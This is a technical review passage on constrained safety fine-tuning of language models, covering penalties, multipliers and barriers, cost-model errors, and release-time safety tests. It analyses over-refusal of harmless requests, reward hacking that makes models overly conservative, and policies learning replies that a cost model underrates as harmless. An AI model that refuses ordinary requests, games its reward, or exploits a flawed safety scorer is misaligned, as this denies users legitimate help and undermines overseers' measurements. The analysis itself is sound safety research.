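In the synthetic test, the barrier accounts for an even smaller part of the loss. Chen and colleagues prove a version of the loss bound that doesn't require convexity in the policy's parameters. Under their assumptions, the reward gap is at most μ per constraint, plus a term that vanishes as the barrier objective's gradient reaches zero and another that vanishes if the policy class is flexible enough. The synthetic test used such a policy class, with three constraints and μ = 0.05, so a barrier with perfect measurements would lose at most 0.15 after converging. ZO-LBPG's gap was 0.58 with low noise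 and 0.93 with high noise, so most of it comes from the error allowances and the short steps they force. The rule that stops training when the gradient is small also never took effect in 2,000 updates, so training hadn't finished.

L3M adds no margin for error and shrinks μ almost to zero, so the policy can finish training very close to the limit. The tradeoff is that L3M doesn't guarantee that the final policy, or any policy during training, stays within that limit.

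The errors in the two multiplier experiments also went in opposite directions. In Dhillon and colleagues' test, training started with a model that broke the constraints and ended with one on the cautious side. In Chen and colleagues' language-model test, the multiplier started at zero with a model well inside the limit, so the first large error was a violation. How cautious a method is depends heavily on where training starts and when it stops.

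### How refusals of harmless requests arise

Refusals depend on more than the weight given to harm. *Localizing Safety Alignment* describes earlier work on a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Removing the direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the refusal of harmless requests to training data. A model trained to refuse harmful requests links refusal to every cue that tends to appear in them, including harmless wording, and then refuses other requests that share the wording. A cost model that reacts to keywords would have a similar effect.

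Lowering the weight on harm reduces such refusals but also makes models less safe. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in supervised fine-tuning by scaling down only the loss on harmful examples. Halving the weight made the models comply with harmless requests more often on most over-refusal benchmarks, but lowered scores on two safety tests from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. The paper's own method, which adjusts gradients using a few directions associated with refusal, reduced over-refusal about as much and kept the safety scores at 0.95 and 0.98. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, a better rule for w can only partly solve the problem, because a single weight affects both necessary and unnecessary refusals.

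### Refusal rates of constrained models

Two benchmarks are commonly used to measure excess caution. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as questions about killing a process, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, with a control set of 600 toxic ones. Without the control set, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting too easy for the newest models.

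The most informative figures for multipliers come from a different test, in which Liang and colleagues asked models harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA and had GPT-4o identify the refusals. The table lists the refusal rates alongside average scores from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, all for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. BFPO is a variant of DPO that ranks responses on helpfulness and harmlessness together. "Safety-first DPO" ranks the more helpful response in a pair higher if both are safe, and the safer one higher otherwise.

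| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO | 0.74 | 1.59 | 6.5% |
| Safety-first DPO | 0.72 | 0.45 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors, from DPO | 2.00 | −3.25 | 10.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | −5.44 | 21.2% |
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | −5.57 | 18.9% |
| Preference vectors, from PPO | 2.47 | −5.93 | 69.8% |

Only Safe RLHF uses a multiplier, and it refused about as often as Reward Soup, which has no limit, so the multiplier is probably not the main cause of its refusals. Liang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which reinforcement learning pushes the harmlessness score so far that the model becomes overly conservative. Results from their own method support this. The model refused 10% of the questions when the preference vectors were built from DPO models and 70% when they were built from PPO models. On the other two base models, refusals rose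 from 16% to 71% and from 26% to 83%.

In this table, refusals mostly increase as average cost falls, so the two kinds of over-conservatism tend to occur together. The two methods with the fewest refusals would both exceed a limit of zero. Safe RLHF ended below both limits Dai and colleagues used (0 and −3), and it might have refused less if its multiplier had brought the policy closer to the limit. But the relationship is loose, since the PPO version of the preference vectors had only a slightly lower cost than Safe RLHF and refused more than three times as often.

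That model also had the highest average reward of the six, even though it refused most of the harmless questions. The reward was measured on a broader mix of prompts than the refusal rate, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, J_R can evidently rise while a model becomes useless for a class of ordinary questions. A developer who looks only at average reward and average cost could easily miss this.

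Other results are more favourable to multipliers. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on XSTest (Safe Compl., Unsafe Ref.)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists April 2026 scores for versions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The original model complied with 95% of the safe prompts, as did the version trained with SACPO, which uses a fixed weight. The versions trained with Safe RLHF and with Lag-DPO, whose name suggests a Lagrangian version of DPO, complied with 98%. The page doesn't describe the training, and three percentage points amount to only seven or eight prompts. The original model's high score also left little room for the methods to differ. At most, these scores suggest that a multiplier doesn't have to make a model refuse more.

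Stricter safety training may reduce helpfulness more. *SafeDPO* (2025) reorders preference pairs using safety labels before applying a slightly modified DPO, so it has no limit on average cost and no multiplier. According to Papernotes' *SafeDPO*, a third-party summary, GPT-4 judged all of the resulting model's responses harmless, but the model refused 12.4% of the XSTest prompts that it should have answered.

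For fixed constants, the clearest evidence is the Qwen3Guard experiment described earlier. Rewarding safety alone made the model refuse almost everything, while a reward that also penalized refusals made it refuse less than before.

Nobody seems to have published a refusal test of any model trained with a barrier. Dhillon and colleagues measured task loss and average scores, and Chen and colleagues measured average helpfulness and harmlessness. L3M's smaller margins are weak evidence about refusals, since a model exactly at its limit can still refuse harmless requests. Dhillon and colleagues have released their code, so someone could train L3M and multiplier models to the same average cost and test both on XSTest and OR-Bench.

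A more direct remedy is to constrain refusals as well. A developer could require the refusal rate on known harmless prompts to stay below, say, 5%, and enforce this second limit with a penalty, a multiplier or a barrier. With a barrier, the bound on the loss would rise only from μ to 2μ. Hounie and colleagues did something similar with multipliers when they required a low probability of refusal on each harmless training prompt. The developer would need a reliable set of harmless prompts, including ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process, because a limit on refusals of easy questions would do little to prevent refusals of these.

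## Errors in the cost model near the limit

Penalties, multipliers and barriers all rely on an estimate of the policy's average cost, which can be wrong because of sampling noise or systematic error. Sampling noise arises because a batch of responses may contain more or fewer harmful ones than the policy usually produces. Systematic error arises when the cost model consistently scores certain kinds of response too high or too low. Larger batches reduce only the noise. The three methods respond differently to noise but in much the same way to systematic error.

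### How sampling noise changes the weight

In the two-reply example, a barrier with μ = 0.1 holds the policy at a margin of about 0.045. Estimating this margin from a batch of about 320 replies from that policy gives a standard error of 0.03. The table shows how each method responds to four possible estimates of the margin, with a multiplier step of 0.1 and a rectified penalty of 20.

| Estimated margin | Weight from the barrier | Weight from the rectified penalty | Change in the multiplier |
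|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.0075 |
| 0.045 (correct) | 2.2 | 0 | −0.0045 |
| 0.015 | 6.7 | 0 | −0.0015 |
| −0.015 | undefined | 20 | +0.0015 |

If the estimate is 0.03 too high half the time and 0.03 too low the other half, the barrier's weight averages 4.0 instead of 2.2. Underestimating the margin raises the weight much more than overestimating it lowers the weight, so noise makes the policy more cautious. With small training steps, the policy would widen its margin to about 0.059, and its average reward would fall from 0.155 to 0.141.

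A strict barrier can't handle a negative estimate of the margin. With batches of 64 replies, about 23% of estimates would be negative even though the policy is within the limit. For these estimates, a relaxed barrier would apply its maximum weight, which is 10 for μ = 0.1 and s = 0.01. L3M's barrier is far more sensitive to estimation errors late in training. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and a true margin of 0.01, overestimating the margin by 0.03 gives a weight of 0.000025, while underestimating it by the same amount gives a weight of a million. Gradient clipping and L3M's running average are then the main protection against noise.

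With a rectified penalty, noise makes it random whether the penalty switches on near the limit. The average weight is w₀ times the share of batches whose estimate is over the limit. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. With w₀ = 20 and small steps, the policy would stay about 0.037 below the limit, where roughly one batch in nine triggers the penalty. With w₀ = 300, the margin would be about 0.07. Noise therefore keeps the policy further below the limit with this method too, especially when the penalty is large.

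The multiplier is the least sensitive to these errors. An error of 0.03 moves λ by only 0.003, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel because λ is a running total. Each error still gives a small push to the oscillation described earlier. With both step sizes at 0.1, such errors would make the average cost fluctuate around the limit with a standard deviation of about 0.004 when β = 1 and 0.013 when β = 0.1. Unlike the barrier, the multiplier adds no safety margin in response to noise, so the policy would be over the limit about half the time.

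### Why margin errors are so expensive for a barrier

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far these errors can throw off ZO-LBPG's updates. The barrier's part of an update is the weight μ/m times the gradient of the margin m. An error in the gradient is therefore multiplied by μ/m. An error in the margin changes the weight itself, at a rate of μ/m², because that is the size of the derivative of μ/m. With one constraint, the bound is

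error in the update ≤ e_g·(1 + 4μ/(3m)) + 8μG·e_m/(3m²),

where e_g and e_m are the largest errors in the gradients and the margin, and G limits how steeply the margin can change. The extra constants arise because ZO-LBPG deliberately uses a low estimate of the margin. The theorem requires e_m to be at most m/8, which keeps that estimate above three quarters of the true margin.

In the two-reply example, with μ = 0.1 and m = 0.045, the weight μ/m is 2.2 and μ/m² is 49, so an error of 0.001 in the margin changes the weight by about 0.05. The theorem only covers errors up to 0.0056, and an error of 0.03 is far outside that range. Getting even the standard error down to 0.0056 would take about 9,000 replies per update.

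The theorem explains most of why ZO-LBPG needs so many samples. The method guarantees only that the margin m stays above a constant times μ. At that distance, μ/m is bounded, but μ/m² grows like 1/μ. Keeping the total error proportional to μ therefore requires estimating the gradients to an accuracy of order μ and the margin to an accuracy of order μ². Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so estimating the margin takes on the order of μ⁻⁴ responses per update.

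Each response also needs several evaluators. ZO-LBPG converts the share of evaluators who approve a response into a score, and because the conversion is nonlinear, errors in the share don't average out. If 60% of people would approve a response and eight evaluate it, the score overstates the margin by roughly 0.05 on average. Sampling more responses doesn't remove this bias, but using more evaluators per response does. The required number of evaluators per response grows like μ⁻², as does the number of updates. Halving μ therefore takes 16 times as many responses per update, four times as many evaluators per response and four times as many updates, which gives the factor of 256 mentioned earlier.

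Chen and colleagues stress that the leading terms in these response counts don't depend on the number of trainable parameters, but for a large network, a lower-order term that does depend on it can be larger. With d parameters and a target accuracy of ε, the margin requires on the order of ε⁻⁶ responses, and the gradient estimates add a term of order d³ε⁻⁵. Ignoring constants, the margin's term is larger only if ε is below 1/d³. That threshold is already 1/512 for the eight parameters in their language-model test, so the gradient term would dominate in any full fine-tuning run.

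### Running averages, confidence bounds and tighter limits

The simplest remedy for noise is to average over recent batches. If the newest batch gets a weight of 0.1, independent errors shrink to about 23% of their original size. An error of ±0.03 becomes ±0.007, and the barrier's weight in the example stays between 1.9 and 2.6.

However, the average lags by about nine updates. If the margin is shrinking by 0.003 per update, the estimate will be about 0.027 too high. At a true margin of 0.045, the weight would be 1.4 instead of 2.2. This error is dangerous because it weakens the barrier just as the policy approaches the limit. For a multiplier, the same delay removes damping and can make the oscillation grow.

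ZO-LBPG instead subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated margin. In the two-reply example, subtracting two standard errors, or 0.06, would leave the policy at a margin of about 0.10, before counting swings in the weight. Its average reward would be 0.10, half the maximum possible within the limit. Chen and colleagues also attribute the barrier's larger reward gap in their synthetic test to the cautious steps needed to keep a safe margin.

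With any of the methods, a developer can also tighten the limit. Lowering it by 0.06 in the example reduces the best attainable objective by about 0.13, close to the multiplier-based estimate of 0.06·λ*. A multiplier needs a smaller buffer against noise than a barrier does, because it averages out more of the errors. At β = 0.1, two standard deviations of its random variation come to only about 0.025, although oscillation may require a larger buffer.

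For a multiplier computed before training, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* suggests resampling the stored prompts many times, computing λ for each resample and using a high value from the resulting range. It presents this as a rule of thumb, without proof. Like any fixed weight above λ*, a λ chosen this way makes the model somewhat less helpful.

### How accurate the cost model is

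Dai and colleagues tested the cost models from Safe RLHF on held-out human judgements. The models from the three rounds correctly identified the more harmful of two responses 74.5%, 76.1% and 74.2% of the time. They matched the human label of safe or unsafe for 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of responses. Another model trained on data from all three rounds scored 70.4% on comparisons and 85.8% on labels.

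The low ranking figures probably partly reflect noise in the human judgements, which had an agreement rate on safety of only 66.5%. If that figure refers to choices between two responses, and annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, each annotator is right about 79% of the time. Even a perfect cost model would then match only about 79% of their recorded choices. The models were therefore probably close to the best score they could get, and more training on similar data would have helped little.

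The drop in label accuracy after the first round is more worrying. The second and third rounds used responses from models that had already gone through safety training, so obviously harmful replies were rarer and the rest were probably harder to judge. If so, the cost model becomes less reliable as the policy gets safer, which is also when the policy is closest to the limit.

### The audit of Safe RLHF's cost model

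Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model marks most harmless replies as harmful, which is a worse problem than noise. They took 1,000 prompts from their own test data, generated replies with Safe RLHF's model and with their own, and scored all the replies with both cost models. Human experts then checked the replies that each cost model marked safe.

| Replies from | Cost model | Marked safe | Confirmed safe | Share confirmed |
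|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Old | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |
| Pandit and colleagues' model | Old | 230 | 217 | 94.3% |
| Pandit and colleagues' model | New | 898 | 842 | 93.8% |

The old cost model's "safe" labels were about as accurate as the new one's, but it marked far fewer replies safe. At least 714 of Safe RLHF's replies were safe, and the old model marked at most 12% of them as such. One reply it scored as unsafe suggested a locksmith to a novelist who had asked about lock-picking. However, the new model marked 72 unsafe replies from Safe RLHF's model as safe, compared with eight for the old one. A policy in training could learn to produce more such unsafe replies.

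Pandit and colleagues attribute these errors to the way Safe RLHF combines comparisons with labels. When annotators compare two harmless replies, the ranking loss pushes up the cost of the slightly worse one. With k replies to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In their example, the better reply has a cost of −0.9, and five replies are enough to raise the other harmless reply's cost to +0.1, above the limit of zero.

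This argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down, which includes the labels of both replies in every comparison, so adding comparisons also adds label terms. With one label term per comparison, the worse reply in the example would settle at −0.45, halfway between the better reply and zero. More generally, comparisons with a reply on the safe side of zero can't by themselves move another harmless reply's score across zero. A second example in the paper gives a loss of about 12 for two correctly ordered scores because it swaps the replies in the formula. With the replies in the right order, the loss is 0.44.

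The old cost model might still rate harmless replies as harmful for other reasons, such as alarming words in them. But the audit's numbers are hard to reconcile with other results. Peng and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated 90.6% of the Safe RLHF model's replies safe, compared with 9.4% in the audit. The prompts were different, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

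Pandit and colleagues also tested the old cost model on 1,000 labelled replies from Safe RLHF's own data. It flagged all 534 unsafe replies but passed only 44 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported between 84.5% and 95.6%. A misplaced cut-off could explain the difference. The cut-off between safe and unsafe is zero for Safe RLHF's scores and 0.5 for the new model's. If the test applied a cut-off well below zero to the old scores, many harmless replies would count as unsafe.

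Results on XSTest also suggest that the cut-off is misplaced. Human judges found that Safe RLHF's model had correctly refused 179 of the 200 unsafe prompts, but the old cost model credited only 14 refusals. A scorer that reacts to keywords might misjudge some refusals, because they often repeat the dangerous words, but it would be surprising if it misjudged nearly all of them.

The labelling gave the new model an advantage in the main audit. Pandit and colleagues built a dataset of 3,680 prompts and responses, and one expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of them. They trained the new cost model on 2,500 examples and tested it on the rest, so the training and test labels reflected the same people's idea of harm. Their rule counted any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. Because the rule was so strict, lenient labelling is unlikely to explain why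 the experts found so many safe replies.

The test on Safe RLHF's data is fairer to the old model, because Pandit and colleagues retrained their own model on the same training split. Their model labelled 97% of the replies correctly, missing eight unsafe replies and flagging 22 safe ones as unsafe. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn Safe RLHF's labels well, but the old model's score of 57.8% needs an independent check before anyone relies on the comparison.

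Better labels may not improve the training signal either, as Dai and colleagues found with the plain safety classifier described earlier. They credit the comparisons with giving training a direction. A classifier can label two clearly harmful replies correctly without scoring them differently, so training may not reward a change from a terrible reply to a merely bad one.

### Why no enforcement rule corrects a biased score

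A penalty, multiplier or barrier acts only on the measured cost. If that cost is wrong, the method enforces the wrong limit. In the two-reply example, suppose the cost model sometimes gives one reply the other's score. This changes how the measured average depends on p, the probability of the risky reply, but the limit stays at −0.8.

| Scoring errors | Measured average cost | Highest p within the measured limit |
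|---|---|---|
| None | 2p − 1 | 10% |
| 5% of each kind of reply | 0.9·(2p − 1) | 5.6% |
| 10% of each kind of reply | 0.8·(2p − 1) | 0% |
| Half of the risky replies | p − 1 | 20% |

If the cost model mislabels 5% of safe replies and 5% of risky ones, the policy can give only about half as many risky replies as the developer intended. If both error rates are above 10%, no policy can meet the limit, and a multiplier would rise forever. If the cost model misses half of the risky replies, every method allows twice as many as intended.

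The table assumes that the cost model's errors are unrelated to which replies the policy favours, but training tends to shift the policy towards replies whose harm the cost model underestimates. Suppose a third reply is as helpful and as harmful as the risky one, but is phrased so that the cost model gives it the same cost as the cautious reply, −1. With a weight w on harm and β = 1, the third reply scores 2 + w and the cautious reply scores w. The policy then prefers the third reply to the cautious one by 7.39 to 1, whatever the value of w. Raising the weight suppresses only the harmful reply that the cost model scores as harmful. Confidence bounds don't help either, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

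Comparing the cost model's scores with human labels does help. In the table's second row, a developer who knows the error rates could move the measured limit to −0.72, which corresponds to the intended 10%. The correct measured limit in the last row would be −0.90. *Safety as a Budget* similarly corrected its scorer with a few hundred labelled responses. But the error rates change as the policy changes, so the developer would need to collect new labels during training, particularly for replies that the cost model has just started to pass.

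A second automatic judge is a cheaper but less reliable check. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports that as λ rose from 0 to 2, the best of several sampled responses became much less harmful according to Safe RLHF's cost model, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. The paper attributes the discrepancy to GPT-4o-mini, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. GPT-4o-mini may well have been rating overall quality. But the same result could arise if a higher λ selected responses that the cost model scored as less harmful but that were no safer. Only human labels could show which explanation is right.

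### A safety test before release

Since enforcement can't be relied on to keep a policy within the limit, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test at the end. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. The finished model answers them, and the method calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

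average + t·(standard deviation)/√n,

where n is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The developer chooses δ, the acceptable chance of error. If the bound is at or under the limit, the method releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep using the old model.

The method can release a model that is over the limit only if the bound falls below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds however the training went, even if the multiplier oscillated, but the risk grows with the number of models the developer tests. With δ = 0.1, ten attempts on fresh prompts could release a model that is over the limit with a probability of up to 65%.

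To make passing the final test likely, HC-RLHF trains with a Lagrange multiplier on a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. This also discourages offsetting a very harmful reply with a very bland one, because both increase the standard deviation. But the training constraint can be much stricter than the test. In the two-reply example, with batches of 64 responses, 1,000 test responses, δ = 0.1 and the multiples that Chittepu and colleagues recommend, training would allow the risky reply about 1.4% of the time. A policy that gave it 8.8% of the time would still pass the test in about half of all attempts.

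Chittepu and colleagues ran the full procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using δ = 0.1 and a limit of zero. Every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit in a larger evaluation. Even with no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. Since the test rejected nothing, the runs are better evidence about the cautious training than about the test's ability to catch a bad model.

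They also trained one three-billion-parameter model with each method at each of five limits, setting aside 4,000 examples for the safety test. Both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. A stricter constraint shouldn't make a model more helpful, so part of the helpfulness result may come from differences between individual training runs.

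The guarantee accounts for sampling noise but not systematic error. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, so a score of zero doesn't mark the boundary between harmless and harmful. They also acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts before and after release, but users looking for weaknesses will send a different mix.

### Constraining more than the average

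*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole cost distributions instead of averages. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the policy's responses and of the reference model's, then compares them rank by rank. It adds up the gaps wherever the policy's cost is lower and uses a multiplier to enforce a minimum total. A developer can give the highest costs more weight. The paper reports that models trained with RAD are more harmless than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar prompts, and about as helpful.

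The constraint is weaker than it appears because it counts ranks where the policy is worse as zero. Suppose the policy lowers the lowest 90% of costs by 1 and raises the highest 10% by 5. The unweighted total is 0.9, although the average cost falls by only 0.4 and the worst replies are much worse. Any policy that lowers the average cost by a given amount meets an unweighted RAD constraint of the same size. The constraint therefore protects against rare severe harm only if it gives the highest costs most of the weight.

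Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a known safe response noticeably less likely. To make this share differentiable, they replace it with the average of max(0, 1 + 10·(z − 0.1)), where z is the degradation on an example and 0.1 is the threshold. The expression simplifies to max(0, 10z), so the threshold cancels out. Requiring its average to be at most 0.05 is the same as requiring the average of max(0, z) to be at most 0.005.

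In the main experiments, the chance constraint is a strict limit on an average. Unlike with an ordinary average, improvements on some examples can't offset damage on others. The constraint guarantees that at most 5% of examples exceed the threshold, and it also accounts for severity. If each damaged example had a degradation of 2, at most 0.25% of examples could be damaged.

Noise is also a problem here because training estimates the constraint from small batches. In a safety batch of ten examples, one example with a degradation of 0.1 contributes twice the allowed degradation to the estimate. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the estimate, which again tightens the limit.

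The method was tested on three models and three tasks, with harmful examples mixed into the fine-tuning data; in the main experiments, they made up half of it. The table shows the results for grade-school mathematics, the hardest task. In each cell, the first figure is the share of 700 harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply, according to an automatic classifier, and the second is the share of mathematics problems solved.

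| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The constraint kept the rate of harmful replies nearly unchanged while the models still learned some mathematics, but the smaller Qwen model reached less than half the accuracy it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The method was less successful at limiting harm in the worst cases, which is its main purpose. On the larger Qwen model, the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm probability rose from 0.78 before fine-tuning to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task.

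The Llama row also shows the danger of measuring safety against a flawed reference. The original model gave harmful replies to 55% of the harmful prompts, and preliminary training on "safe" responses raised this to 79% before the poisoned fine-tuning began. The constraint then preserved this behaviour, because it measures only whether the "safe" responses become less likely. Entesari and Fazlyab propose applying the chance constraint instead to a learned scorer's ratings of the model's own replies. This would measure what the model writes, but the scorer's systematic errors would again affect the result.
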